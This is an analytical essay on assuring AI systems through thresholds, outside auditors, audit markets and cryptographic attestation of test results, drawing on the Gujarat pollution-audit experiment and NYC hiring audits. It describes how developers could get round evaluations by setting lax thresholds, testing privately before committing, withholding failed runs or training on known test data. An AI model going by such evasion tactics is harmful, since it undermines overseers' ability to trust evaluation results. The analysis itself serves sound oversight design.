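Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a gate that decides whether a company may deploy an agent based on its pass rate in simulated tests. The gate approves the agent if the rate is at least 95% and blocks it if the rate is below 80%. A senior person has to approve agents that fall in between. A signed certificate would tie the verdict to one version of the agent and expire after a fixed time.

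The two cut-offs come from the gate's implementation on FAOS, a platform from a company Tuan founded. The paper describes them as "illustrative engineering parameters" that nobody has calibrated against real incidents. None of the agents in the pilot reached 95%.

A pass rate also counts all failures equally. The paper's motivating case is an agent at a Vietnamese bank that screened new customers and missed two matches with the UN sanctions list, for which the law would hold the bank liable. A 95% rule would approve an agent that made five such mistakes in 100 tests. Luck also affects the result when a test is short. The pilot's test suites had 30 scenarios each, and an agent that truly passes 90% of scenarios has about an 18% chance of passing at least 29, the number needed to meet a 95% rule.

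The pilot tested a way to generate the scenarios from a structured description of an industry's roles, rules and metrics. It didn't test the gate, which is still a proposed design. The scenarios covered 48% of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33% for scenarios built around stock characters. A plain prompt covered 41% and a prompt with text excerpts from the same description covered 45%, but neither result differed significantly from the 48%. The certificate's design requires 95% coverage, so no agent in the pilot could have earned one.

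The researchers also planted 25 faults in agents. The new scenarios exposed 40% of them, the lowest share of the four methods, but exposed 51% and 56% when other AI models generated the scenarios. An agent could therefore pass every test and still have a serious fault.

Tuan and Sanyal used an AI model as the judge throughout, and one author designed both the industry description and the checklist for measuring coverage. They withheld 30% of the rules from the generator to prevent circularity, but they concede that this was a "pseudo-control" because the same author designed both documents.

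### An outside assessor without the evidence

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) have outsiders do the whole assessment. Assessors interview everyone involved, from executives to the people the system affects, and collect the data, code, models and documents. They then grade 41 topics, from the system's purpose to its monitoring, once for the process and once for the outcome, on a scale from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading"). The lowest of the 82 grades determines the overall rating.

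| Worst situation in any of the 82 grades | Overall rating |
| --- | --- |
| The assessors lack the access to give a grade | 1: inadequate access |
| A grade of 1 | 2: below baseline expectations |
| A grade of 2 | 3: meets the baseline, but not best practice |
| All grades are 3 or 4 | 4: meets best practice |

This is much stricter than a pass rate, because 81 good grades can't make up for one bad one. It also penalises secrecy, since a company that withholds the evidence for a single grade gets the lowest rating. Under the laws and frameworks described earlier, withholding information usually has little consequence for a developer.

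The team tried the method on a large company's retired tool for labelling business documents and on a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the labelling tool and seven about the housing system. The interviews revealed problems that a test score would not have shown. The company had built its tool largely to show that it was doing something with AI, and one of the designers described it as "building something that no one was asking for".

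Kim and colleagues collected no data, model results or documents in either pilot, so they had no basis for grading the outcomes. Under their own rule, both systems seem to deserve a rating of 1, but the paper's main text rates neither. The researchers see the lack of material as part of a wider problem, since outsiders rarely get such material unless the law requires it.

The researchers also showed the method to six professionals, who mostly found it clear and comprehensive. One could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to it, and others warned that different assessors might reach different grades. The grades rely on words such as "some" and "most", and nobody has had two assessors rate the same system. The researchers drew the criteria from earlier literature and their own experience, so even here the people who wrote the threshold also applied it, although they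 had no stake in the systems.

### Who chooses the number

| Trial | Sets the threshold | Measures and judges | What an outsider can recheck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotion recognition | The system's developers | The same people | Accuracy and group gaps |
| OSCAL credit model | The method's designers | Their software | The whole run, including the policy |
| Governance-as-code | The provider, through a formula | The pipeline, then human reviewers | The formula and some of the rules, without the inputs |
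| Agent gate | The platform's designers | An AI judge | The pilot's checklists and analysis; there is no certified agent |
| Third-party prototype | Outside researchers | The same researchers | The grading rules, without the evidence |

Automation makes checks quicker to repeat. Paul and Nandy's full set of pre-release tests adds about 45 minutes, so a company can run it on every version, while few could carry out a 72-hour manual audit each time. Automation also makes a verdict easier to trace, because the record connects a failed test to the metric, threshold and risk behind it.

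Keeping the policy file under version control would also help establish when a threshold was set. If the file's history shows that somebody lowered a limit from 0.80 to 0.70 the day after a failed run, an auditor can ask why. But the OSCAL evidence from these runs is stored on the machine of the developer, who can still delete failed runs or rewrite the history.

None of this settles what the threshold should be. If the emotion-recognition team had used Cilla Ugarte and colleagues' format, an empty reason field next to the 60% would have been obvious, but the team could have filled it with "expert judgement" instead of a real argument. Paul and Nandy concede that their thresholds currently rest on expert judgement, and that a pass certifies "only the criteria encoded".

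However, the format could let different parties fill in different fields. OSCAL already separates the catalogue of requirements from the results of testing against them. A regulator could publish the catalogue with the thresholds and metric definitions filled in, and a developer would run the tests without being able to edit either. That would turn a grade 3 self-certification into grade 2.

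## Evidence on outside auditors

If an outside auditor did the measuring and judging and a regulator set the ratio, the hiring model would drop to grade 0. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028, and six American companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026. But the grade depends only on who does the work. Who hires the auditor may matter as much, and the best evidence on this comes from factories.

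### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the plant's smoke and wastewater, and sends the readings to the state's pollution regulator. Each pollutant has a legal limit. The plant doesn't set the limits, take the readings or give the verdict, so this is a grade 0 arrangement, although the plant chooses and pays the auditor.

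Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment to find out what that does to the readings. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly moved about half of them to a new system with four parts:

- random assignment: the researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result
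- central payment: the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a common fund, whatever the readings were
- back-checks: staff from engineering colleges came back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later
- pay for accuracy, in the second year only: the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

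The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the same colleges to a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne dust and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit, so more than half of the passes were probably wrong.

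The auditors had apparently been making up readings that would pass without attracting attention. Their readings piled up just under the limit, but the back-checks did not. If the pile-up had an innocent cause, such as plants spending only as much on filters as they needed to pass, or the regulator setting the limit where most plants already were, the back-checks would have shown it too. The auditors also reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, presumably because it costs less to write down a narrow pass than to take a proper sample.

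The pattern held across pollutants. These approximate figures come from the regressions of Duflo and colleagues:

| Share of readings, all pollutants | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within the limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to the back-check | 56% | 62% |
| Just under the limit, according to the auditor | 37% | 18% |
| Just under the limit, according to the back-check | 10% | 9% |

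The new system cut the gap between the first two rows from 29 points to 5, or about 80%. Some false reports remained, since auditors still reported about twice as many readings just under the limit as the back-checks found.

Better auditors joining the new system can't explain the change. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading at a plant in the new system. This also suggests that most of these auditors knew how to measure pollution and had been responding to their incentives.

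Under the old system, plants hired their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

Gujarat already had most of the safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. The regulator certified audit teams and renewed their certification every two years. It capped each team at 15 plants a year, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years running, and could decertify anyone who filed false reports. I find this the most useful fact in the study because it shows how little those rules achieve if the client still chooses the auditor.

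Duflo and colleagues can't separate the effects of the four parts, since every plant in the new system got all of them. Pay for accuracy may have helped by itself, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when that pay began. But the parts probably depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could easily take a higher fee and still report inaccurately. Even with back-checks, they would have a reason to be known as lenient if they weren't randomly assigned.

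Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system six months after the last audits, and nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The regulator's penalties explain this fairly well, since honest readings gave plants little reason to cut pollution unless the regulator acted on them. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% when a plant was over ten times the limit.

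In 2015 the regulator made random assignment a general rule, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to. The new rules also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

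Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, though they believe the conflict of interest exists in every third-party audit market. An auditor of the hiring model who reports 0.75 against a limit of 0.8 may not get next year's contract. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, this one doesn't need to invent a figure, because testing the model on a slightly different pool of past applicants might produce a genuine 0.81.

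Back-checks would be easier for AI in one respect. Smoke changes from week to week, but a developer can freeze a version of a model, so a second team can test exactly what the first team tested. If two teams each draw 1,000 random attacks and the model's true failure rate is 49%, their results will differ by less than about 4.4 points 95% of the time. A larger gap would be a reason to investigate, and an auditor whose results were always lower than the second team's would stand out after a few audits. The second team has to draw its own test items, because rerunning the first auditor's items would catch an invented score but not items chosen to make the model look safer.

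A harder problem is that AI mostly lacks legal limits like those in Gujarat. Random assignment and central payment made auditors there report truthfully against limits that someone else had set. An auditor drawn by lot would still have to pass the hiring model at 0.75 if the vendor's own policy set the minimum at 0.7.

The experiment also had more auditors, with 42 firms auditing plants in the two regions in the first year, so a lottery was simple to run. Only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model, and each developer is a large part of the market. An organisation that loses OpenAI's goodwill may lose much of its access, which is more serious than an auditor losing one plant out of fifteen. METR has admitted that a similar concern influenced some of its editing after the July breach.

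### Hiring audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The city's rules define the main figure, the impact ratio, which is 0.75 for the hiring model. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could post that figure and keep using the model, although it might still face a discrimination claim.

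For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers, or fewer than 5%, and the notice to applicants that the law also requires from 13.

These numbers don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some presumably don't use such tools. Others may use one but have decided that the law doesn't cover it, because the city's rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that it doesn't need an audit. The rest may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" instead of non-compliance because a missing page looks the same in all three cases.

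Nearly all of the audits that employers posted had impact ratios above 0.8. In Gujarat, an excess of passing results turned out to mean false readings, but here employers may simply have withheld bad results, as Wright and colleagues also suggest. An employer who sees a ratio of 0.75 can stop using the tool, or decide that the law never applied, and post nothing. Eighteen audits are far too few to tell these explanations apart, and the auditors could all have been honest. Withholding bad audits creates the same problem as reporting only the best of ten test runs. A public list of every audit that an employer commissions, made before the auditor starts, would do more to solve this problem than stricter auditors would.

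Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller reviewed it in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city department responsible relied mostly on complaints and had received two in two years, as one would expect when rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Their review was in effect a back-check on the regulator, and its result was similar to that of the back-checks in Gujarat.

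### The Delve allegations

Another weak point is the paperwork that passes between the client and the auditor. In 2026, critics alleged that Delve, a startup that sells software for getting through security audits, had written auditors' conclusions in advance, and that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical. Delve denied wrongdoing and said that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the final reports.

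These are allegations, and the similarity of the reports is weaker evidence than it sounds, because audit reports contain a lot of standard wording and companies that use the same software will describe similar controls. Proof that a conclusion was written before the auditor saw the client's evidence would be much stronger, and dated records of both could settle whether that happened. None of the reports concerned the safety of an AI model. But if the allegations are true, a buyer reading a report with an independent firm's name on it had no way to tell that the firm had checked very little. AI developers will probably use similar software to prepare for audits, so anyone designing an audit scheme should decide who may draft the findings.

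### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for auditors to choose their own criteria, also includes a scale of AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditors can conclude | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice; proposed as the baseline for frontier AI |
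| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, taking fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditors in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

No AI audit today can rule out that the developer misled the auditor. I think audit reports should say this on the front, and a scale that required it would be an improvement even if nobody ever reached its top level. The plants in Gujarat knew when the auditors were coming and could turn on their filters for the day. A developer that chooses which model, logs and staff the auditor sees has far more control than those plants had.

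The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security and wider social harms such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and their findings would lapse automatically if an important assumption stopped being true. They would have confidential access ranging from the model's internals and training process to staff interviews. The company could publish a summary or redacted version of the report, while its board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would get the full version.

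The proposal is less settled on money. It recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them depend less on their clients. It also calls for governments to set up an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modeled on the body that Congress created in 2002 to oversee the accountants of public companies. That body decides who may audit, investigates and sets fines.

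Several co-authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and would gain from more demand for audits. That doesn't make their argument wrong, and they acknowledge that developers usually grant access through individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

### Licensed verifiers

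Connecticut's pilot of independent verification organisations is one of several schemes for licensing private checkers. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) sets out a well-known version, in which governments would require companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. The government would license these regulators and set the outcomes they must achieve, and the regulators would compete to find better ways of achieving them.

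Licensing verifiers is appealing because the state doesn't have to know how to test a model, only what it wants and whether a verifier is delivering it. However, verifiers may compete on leniency. The government can withdraw the licence of a verifier that passes bad systems, which is supposed to prevent this, but Gujarat's auditors were lenient even though the regulator could withdraw their licences. The threat works only if someone regularly checks the verifiers' results, and for catastrophic risks the state can't wait for the bad outcome to find out who was lenient. So a licensing scheme needs its own back-checks, and preferably a lottery to assign verifiers.

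The state's objectives also have to be precise, or a lenient verifier can simply interpret them away.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to four layers of control. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and for unauthorised access to other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems reported.

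Outside auditing is a real change for companies that mostly judged themselves before. But the National Law Review points out that the accord has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, how to test, or what the report must contain. The government doesn't select or approve the auditors, and the companies don't have to publish anything, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed.

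The audit is also narrow, because it covers only whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer that sets itself a lenient limit could therefore pass.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. Each will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) quotes a commitment to have "minimum internal standards" for the controls in place by 31 January 2027, and an aim for the board committees to meet by that date.

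The companies will therefore hire their auditors at least a month before the standards for the controls are due. This could be useful if the auditors get to criticise the drafts. But a company could also end up settling the standards with an auditor it has already hired, who wants to keep the job. Stan reports that the auditors have no set deadline for finishing their work.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more optimistic. It likes that developers can choose their own auditors without government licensing, but the Gujarat result counts against this, because the client's freedom to choose was the problem there. Cato also argues that the public promise lets the Federal Trade Commission punish a company that breaks it. That is plausible, and resembles how California turns a developer's own framework into a legal duty. Cato itself asks who would decide whether a control is "robust",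 and whether a good audit would protect a company from prosecution.

### A standards body run by developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation that would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) first reported the details in September, including that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives its tentative name and reports that it would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers. Nobody has specified what the organisation could do to a member that ignored it.

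The comparison with FINRA leaves out the important fact that FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The developers first wanted federal oversight too, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Without federal oversight, the audited companies would be responsible for both the standard and the auditor's certificate.

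Shared standards would still have some advantages over current practice. If three developers used the same test and the same limit, an outsider could compare them, and none of them could quietly drop its limit the way xAI did. Rivals also have a motive to complain about each other. However, they might agree on a limit that all of them already meet, as happened with the fivefold threshold for AI research that Anterola and colleagues took from the companies' own policies.

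Smaller companies also worry about competing under rules that their rivals wrote. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He has an interest in saying so, but he is right that the dispute is about who writes the rules.

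The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who writes the criteria | Who picks and pays the auditor | Who sees the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat, old system | The law | The plant | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | The law | A lottery; a common fund | The plant and the regulator |
| Local Law 144 | The city defines the ratio, with no pass mark | The employer or the software vendor | The public, if the employer posts it |
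| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The auditor, alongside laws and the company's policies | The company, with limits on shopping around | The company's leaders, with a summary for outsiders |
| Licensed verifiers | The state sets outcomes; the verifier chooses the tests | Usually the company, from a licensed list | Depends on the law |
| White House accord | The company | The company | The company's board |
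| Planned standards body | Its member companies | Undecided; the body would certify auditors | Undecided |

Every arrangement in the table except the experiment lets the company choose its auditor or leaves the matter open.

### Credit ratings and scarce experts

People who doubt that outside auditors can work often cite the credit-rating agencies. Bond issuers pay these agencies to rate their bonds, and the agencies gave high ratings to bundles of debt that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of bias in ratings. One found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged these bundles more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

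This is good evidence against letting developers pay auditors directly. I don't think it is evidence against outside auditors, because the second study also shows that who pays them makes a difference, and Gujarat shows that this can be changed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed the standards body, expects most of its funding to come from the industry. That need not be a problem if each company pays a fixed levy and can neither choose its auditor nor withhold the fee.

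The comparison holds better for some audit questions than for others. Another person can check a dust reading by repeating it a week later, and can check a claim like "The model failed 49% of these attacks" in the same way. A claim like "the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk" is closer to a credit rating, which is a judgement about the future, and by the time it turns out to be wrong the agency has been paid. Central payment should help with both kinds of claim, but back-checks work properly only on repeatable measurements, which is another reason to want thresholds that somebody can test.

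The other common objection is that there aren't enough experts. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats the shortage as a main obstacle and suggests that several organisations could combine their skills on one audit. Some of the measures against bias make the shortage worse. Cooling-off periods exclude the people who know how a developer works, and a new auditor every year would spend much of that year learning the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors have a lot to learn, such as a company's books.

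Assigning auditors by lot for several years at a time would keep most of the benefit, since the company still couldn't pick or dismiss its auditor. Back-checks, which repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests, also need fewer experts than full audits. They require access to the model and some computing time, and the trials of automated compliance pipelines suggest that software could do much of the work.

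Another question is who would pay extra for a strict auditor. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* argues that AI has become what the economist George Akerlof called a market for lemons. Buyers can't tell a careful developer from one that copies its marketing, so they discount both, and the careful one never earns back what it spent. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% expected companies with stronger responsible-AI practices to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Independent certification is supposed to show buyers which developers are careful.

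Buyers who can't judge a developer will also struggle to judge its certifier, so the lemons problem recurs among certifiers, since a lenient certificate looks the same as a strict one. In Gujarat, the audit market had pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence elsewhere that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but reputation was evidently not enough to solve the problem. Publishing back-check results for each auditor would give buyers a number to judge them by.

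## Cryptographic and hardware attestation of test results

A back-check requires someone to measure the system again, and developers often won't allow that. A model's weights are a trade secret, and the auditor may want to keep the test questions secret too, so that nobody trains a model on them. Cryptographers and hardware engineers have built several schemes for checking a result under these conditions. The schemes can tie a result to a particular model and test, but they can't show that the threshold is sensible.

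### Committing to a threshold

The simplest scheme needs only a hash function, which computes a file's digest, or fingerprint. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces a 64-character string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) lists the two properties of a commitment: it reveals nothing about the file (hiding), and the file's owner can't later substitute a different one (binding).

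Suppose the hiring vendor writes this file in January:

```
Measure     women's shortlisting rate / men's
Pass if     measured ratio is at least 0.80
Sample      1,400 applications, drawn by the auditor
Test code   fingerprint 5c1e...
Runs        one; an abandoned run counts as a fail
Random      40 random characters
```

Suppose that in January a vendor writes a minimum passing score of 0.80 in a file, adds some random characters, and publishes the file's hash while keeping the file private. In March an auditor runs the test and measures 0.75. The vendor then releases the file, and anyone can hash it, check that the result matches the January hash, and see that the model failed. If the vendor changes 0.80 to 0.70 before releasing the file, the hashes won't match. The rest of the file is easy to guess, so without the random characters a competitor could find the threshold before the release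 by hashing versions with 0.70, 0.71 and so on until one matched.

A hash is useful when the file contains something that must stay hidden until the test is over, such as the prompts in a weapons evaluation. Otherwise, the vendor might as well publish the file itself in January.

The vendor still has several ways to cheat:

- commit to 0.70, since the hash of a lax threshold is as valid as any other
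- run the test quietly in December, see 0.75, and then commit to 0.75
- commit to several files with different thresholds and release only the one that suits
- fail the test and never release the file.

A public register would stop the vendor from keeping spare files or hiding a failure, provided it listed every commitment under the vendor's name and set a date for releasing each file. It would not address a lax threshold or the December test.

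Researchers already use commitments in their own experiments. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a test of whether models can reason in worlds with different laws of physics. The team locked each world's specification with a SHA-256 hash and a tag in git, a version-control program, and explained how to recompute the hashes. For two of the three worlds, it locked a second round with a paragraph added to the prompt, and the headline pass rates come from that round. The commitments didn't prevent a second attempt, but the team lists both rounds. The git tags are weak evidence of when the specifications were locked, because git takes the date from the user's computer.

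A rule for judging a result can be recorded before the judgment but still be written too late. *How a Prediction Dies* (2026) reports on a group of AI agents that set a rule for judging one of their predictions. They recorded the rule on a public ledger 3.4 days before the judgment, and its hash was the same at both points. But the agents had worked out the rule's definitions, including its deadline, after seeing some of the data. The paper discloses this and doesn't call the rule pre-registered in the strong sense.

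A commitment can also deal with the best-of-ten problem. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) describes a protocol for discoveries claimed by AI research agents. The tester registers the task, the baseline, the stopping rule and the statistical analysis before the run, and the evaluator keeps the final scores sealed until the agent's entry is frozen. To pass, the lower confidence bound on the improvement must reach a registered minimum. Every audit uses up part of a fixed error budget once it starts, even if it is never finished. Splitting a 5% budget equally among ten tests would leave 0.5% for each. For the model with a failure rate near 50%, the required score on 1,000 items would then be the 45.9% calculated earlier. The number of tests would come from the register, though a developer could still run unregistered practice tests.

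*OVIG* (2026), a method for checking that a hired company trained a model as agreed, commits its pass boundary to a blockchain before the work starts. Its stated assumptions include an honestly calibrated boundary and an honest majority on the committee meant to check the calibration.

### Signed records and public logs

After the test, somebody has to record what happened in a form that others can check. Software companies already have a format for this, because they needed to show that the program a user downloads is the one its developers built. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes the in-toto framework, in which each step of building a program leaves a signed record. A statement names its subject (the file it concerns), its predicate type (the kind of statement) and its predicate (the content). A laboratory's record for the hiring model might look like this:

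```
Subject          hiring model 4.1, fingerprint 9f2b...
Predicate type   fairness test result
Predicate        applications: fingerprint 71ac...
                 test code: fingerprint 5c1e...
                 January policy: fingerprint d04e...
                 ratio: 0.75
Signed by        the testing laboratory
```

An employer that runs the model on its own servers can hash its copy, compare the hash with the subject line, check the signature and look up the January policy. The ratio is below 0.80, so the employer can reach the verdict alone. But if the vendor hosts the model, the employer never sees the file and cannot hash it.

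Signing used to require guarding a secret key for years. Sigstore, a software signing system, issues short-lived keys tied to an identity the signer already has and records each signature in a transparency log, a public list that its operator can extend but can't secretly edit. The log works much like a hash chain, so anyone who saved an earlier fingerprint would notice a change. The vendor could record its January commitment in the same log, which would establish the commitment's date as long as someone independent runs the log and someone monitors it.

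Several groups want to use these tools for AI. According to *Sentry* (2025), Google's Model Transparency initiative proposes using Sigstore for machine-learning models, along with SLSA, a set of specifications for documenting how software was made. *Atlas* (2025) applies similar records to a model's whole life cycle. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes bundling test reports, security attestations and legal declarations under a specific version of the policy, then hashing the bundle. A vendor could not replace a report after an accident without changing the hash, but it could still leave an unfavorable report out of the original bundle.

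Buyers may do more than legislators to spread such records. Wasi and colleagues expect AI records to spread as software bills of materials did. These lists of a program's components became a de facto requirement through a US executive order and government purchasing rules.

A record signed by the vendor is only the vendor's own claim, and even one signed by a laboratory supports a narrow conclusion. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating signed provenance as automatic proof that a system meets a requirement. For example, every line in the record above can be authentic even if the model does not meet the requirement.

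### A judge who can't supply the evidence

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes separating the party that gives the verdict from those that supply the evidence, by copying how institutions treat powerful people. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a different source. Nobody inspects the doctor's reasoning. Salfeld-Nebgen applies this "institutional attestation" to AI agents in four steps:

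1. The agent declares the action it wants to take. A program called the hub issues a random identifier for the request and lists the evidence required.
2. The agent collects the evidence from independent services. Each service checks one condition and signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and applies a fixed policy. It refuses the action if anything is missing.
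4. If the policy allows the action, the hub carries it out or issues a narrow permission. It records the evidence and the decision in a log that reveals any later change.

The hub can't forge evidence because it doesn't hold the services' signing keys, and the agent can't reuse evidence from an earlier request because each identifier belongs to one request. Anyone with access to the log can apply the policy to the same facts and should get the same verdict.

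In one example, an agent wants to release new software. The policy requires all tests to pass, test coverage of at least 80% of the code, approval of the change by two people and a scan that finds no serious flaws. In the sample evidence, coverage is 94.2%. For the hiring model, the governed action would be putting version 4.1 into use. The employer could attest the shortlisting ratio from its own records, and a laboratory could attest the model's fingerprint. The hub would compare the ratio with 0.80.

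How much this improves on self-certification depends on who runs the services. In the software example they are a build system, a code-review system and a security scanner, which usually belong to the company releasing the software. ISO would call that a first-party assessment, however many keys are involved. Someone also has to decide which services count and write the policy, and the example gives no reason for the 80%. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that the hub can verify a signature but not whether the signed claim is true, and that the organisation is responsible for choosing the right rule. The published proof of concept includes worked examples but no measurements of speed or resistance to attack.

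### Zero-knowledge evaluation

A vendor that hosts its own model could use a zero-knowledge proof instead of asking others to trust a signature. The proof would convince a checker that the model with a given fingerprint produced these outputs from these inputs, without revealing anything else.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave an early demonstration on a range of small models. Their method works as follows:

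1. The developer converts the model into a circuit, a long list of arithmetic conditions that all hold only if the model ran correctly. This produces a large key for making proofs and a small public key for checking them.
2. The developer chooses a test set and runs the model on it in the usual way.
3. For each item, the developer generates a proof that the secret weights turn this input into this output. Every proof contains a hash of the weights, so a checker can see that one model answered all the items.
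4. The developer combines the proofs. The simplest way is to publish them all with the outputs, so that anyone can calculate the score. Alternatively, a further proof covers all the others and reveals only the score.

The final proof could also hide the ratio and establish only that it is at least 0.80. The 0.80 has to be public, because otherwise the vendor would prove only that its ratio meets a threshold nobody else knows. Proving only a pass reveals the least, but an employer with a stricter limit, or anyone who wants to apply a guard band, needs the measured ratio. Publishing every output is the most useful option, because outsiders can also check things the vendor didn't mention. South and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where an overall accuracy figure doesn't show that results are much better for white and male faces.

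Job applications are personal data, so the hiring vendor couldn't publish its inputs. It could hash the set and separately prove facts about it, such as that it contains 700 women and 700 men, but it could still have picked unusually strong women. South and colleagues suggest proofs of this kind, though they point out that a score on a wholly secret test means little by itself.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) shows that even with an honest test set, a model can pass on data its developer knew beforehand and do much worse on fresh data. The developer should therefore commit to the model first, and the auditor should then test it on unseen items.

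### What proofs cost

In the 2024 demonstration, a small image classifier with about 20,000 parameters needed 3.1 seconds per proof. At that speed, a hiring model of similar size would need about 72 minutes to prove its results for 1,400 applications. The largest language model in the demonstration, with 250,000 parameters, needed 46 minutes to prove one token (a word or part of a word) and a proving key of 219 GB. Proving 1,400 one-token answers would have taken about 45 days.

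Larger models have since become feasible. In the table, the time per token is each published proving time divided by the number of tokens, or is calculated from the published speed.

| System | Model | Proving time per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 2,781 s |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.39 s |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 51 s |
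| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | 13 billion | 0.26 s |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.015–0.024 s |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 0.009 s |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the hardware and the statements proved differ. The figures for zkLLM and Sable come from *Sable* (2026), which acknowledges that part of Sable's advantage comes from a faster graphics processor and that the system doesn't yet hide the weights. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters per token. The figure for *zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes from a 512-token input and covers only the operations the system proves.

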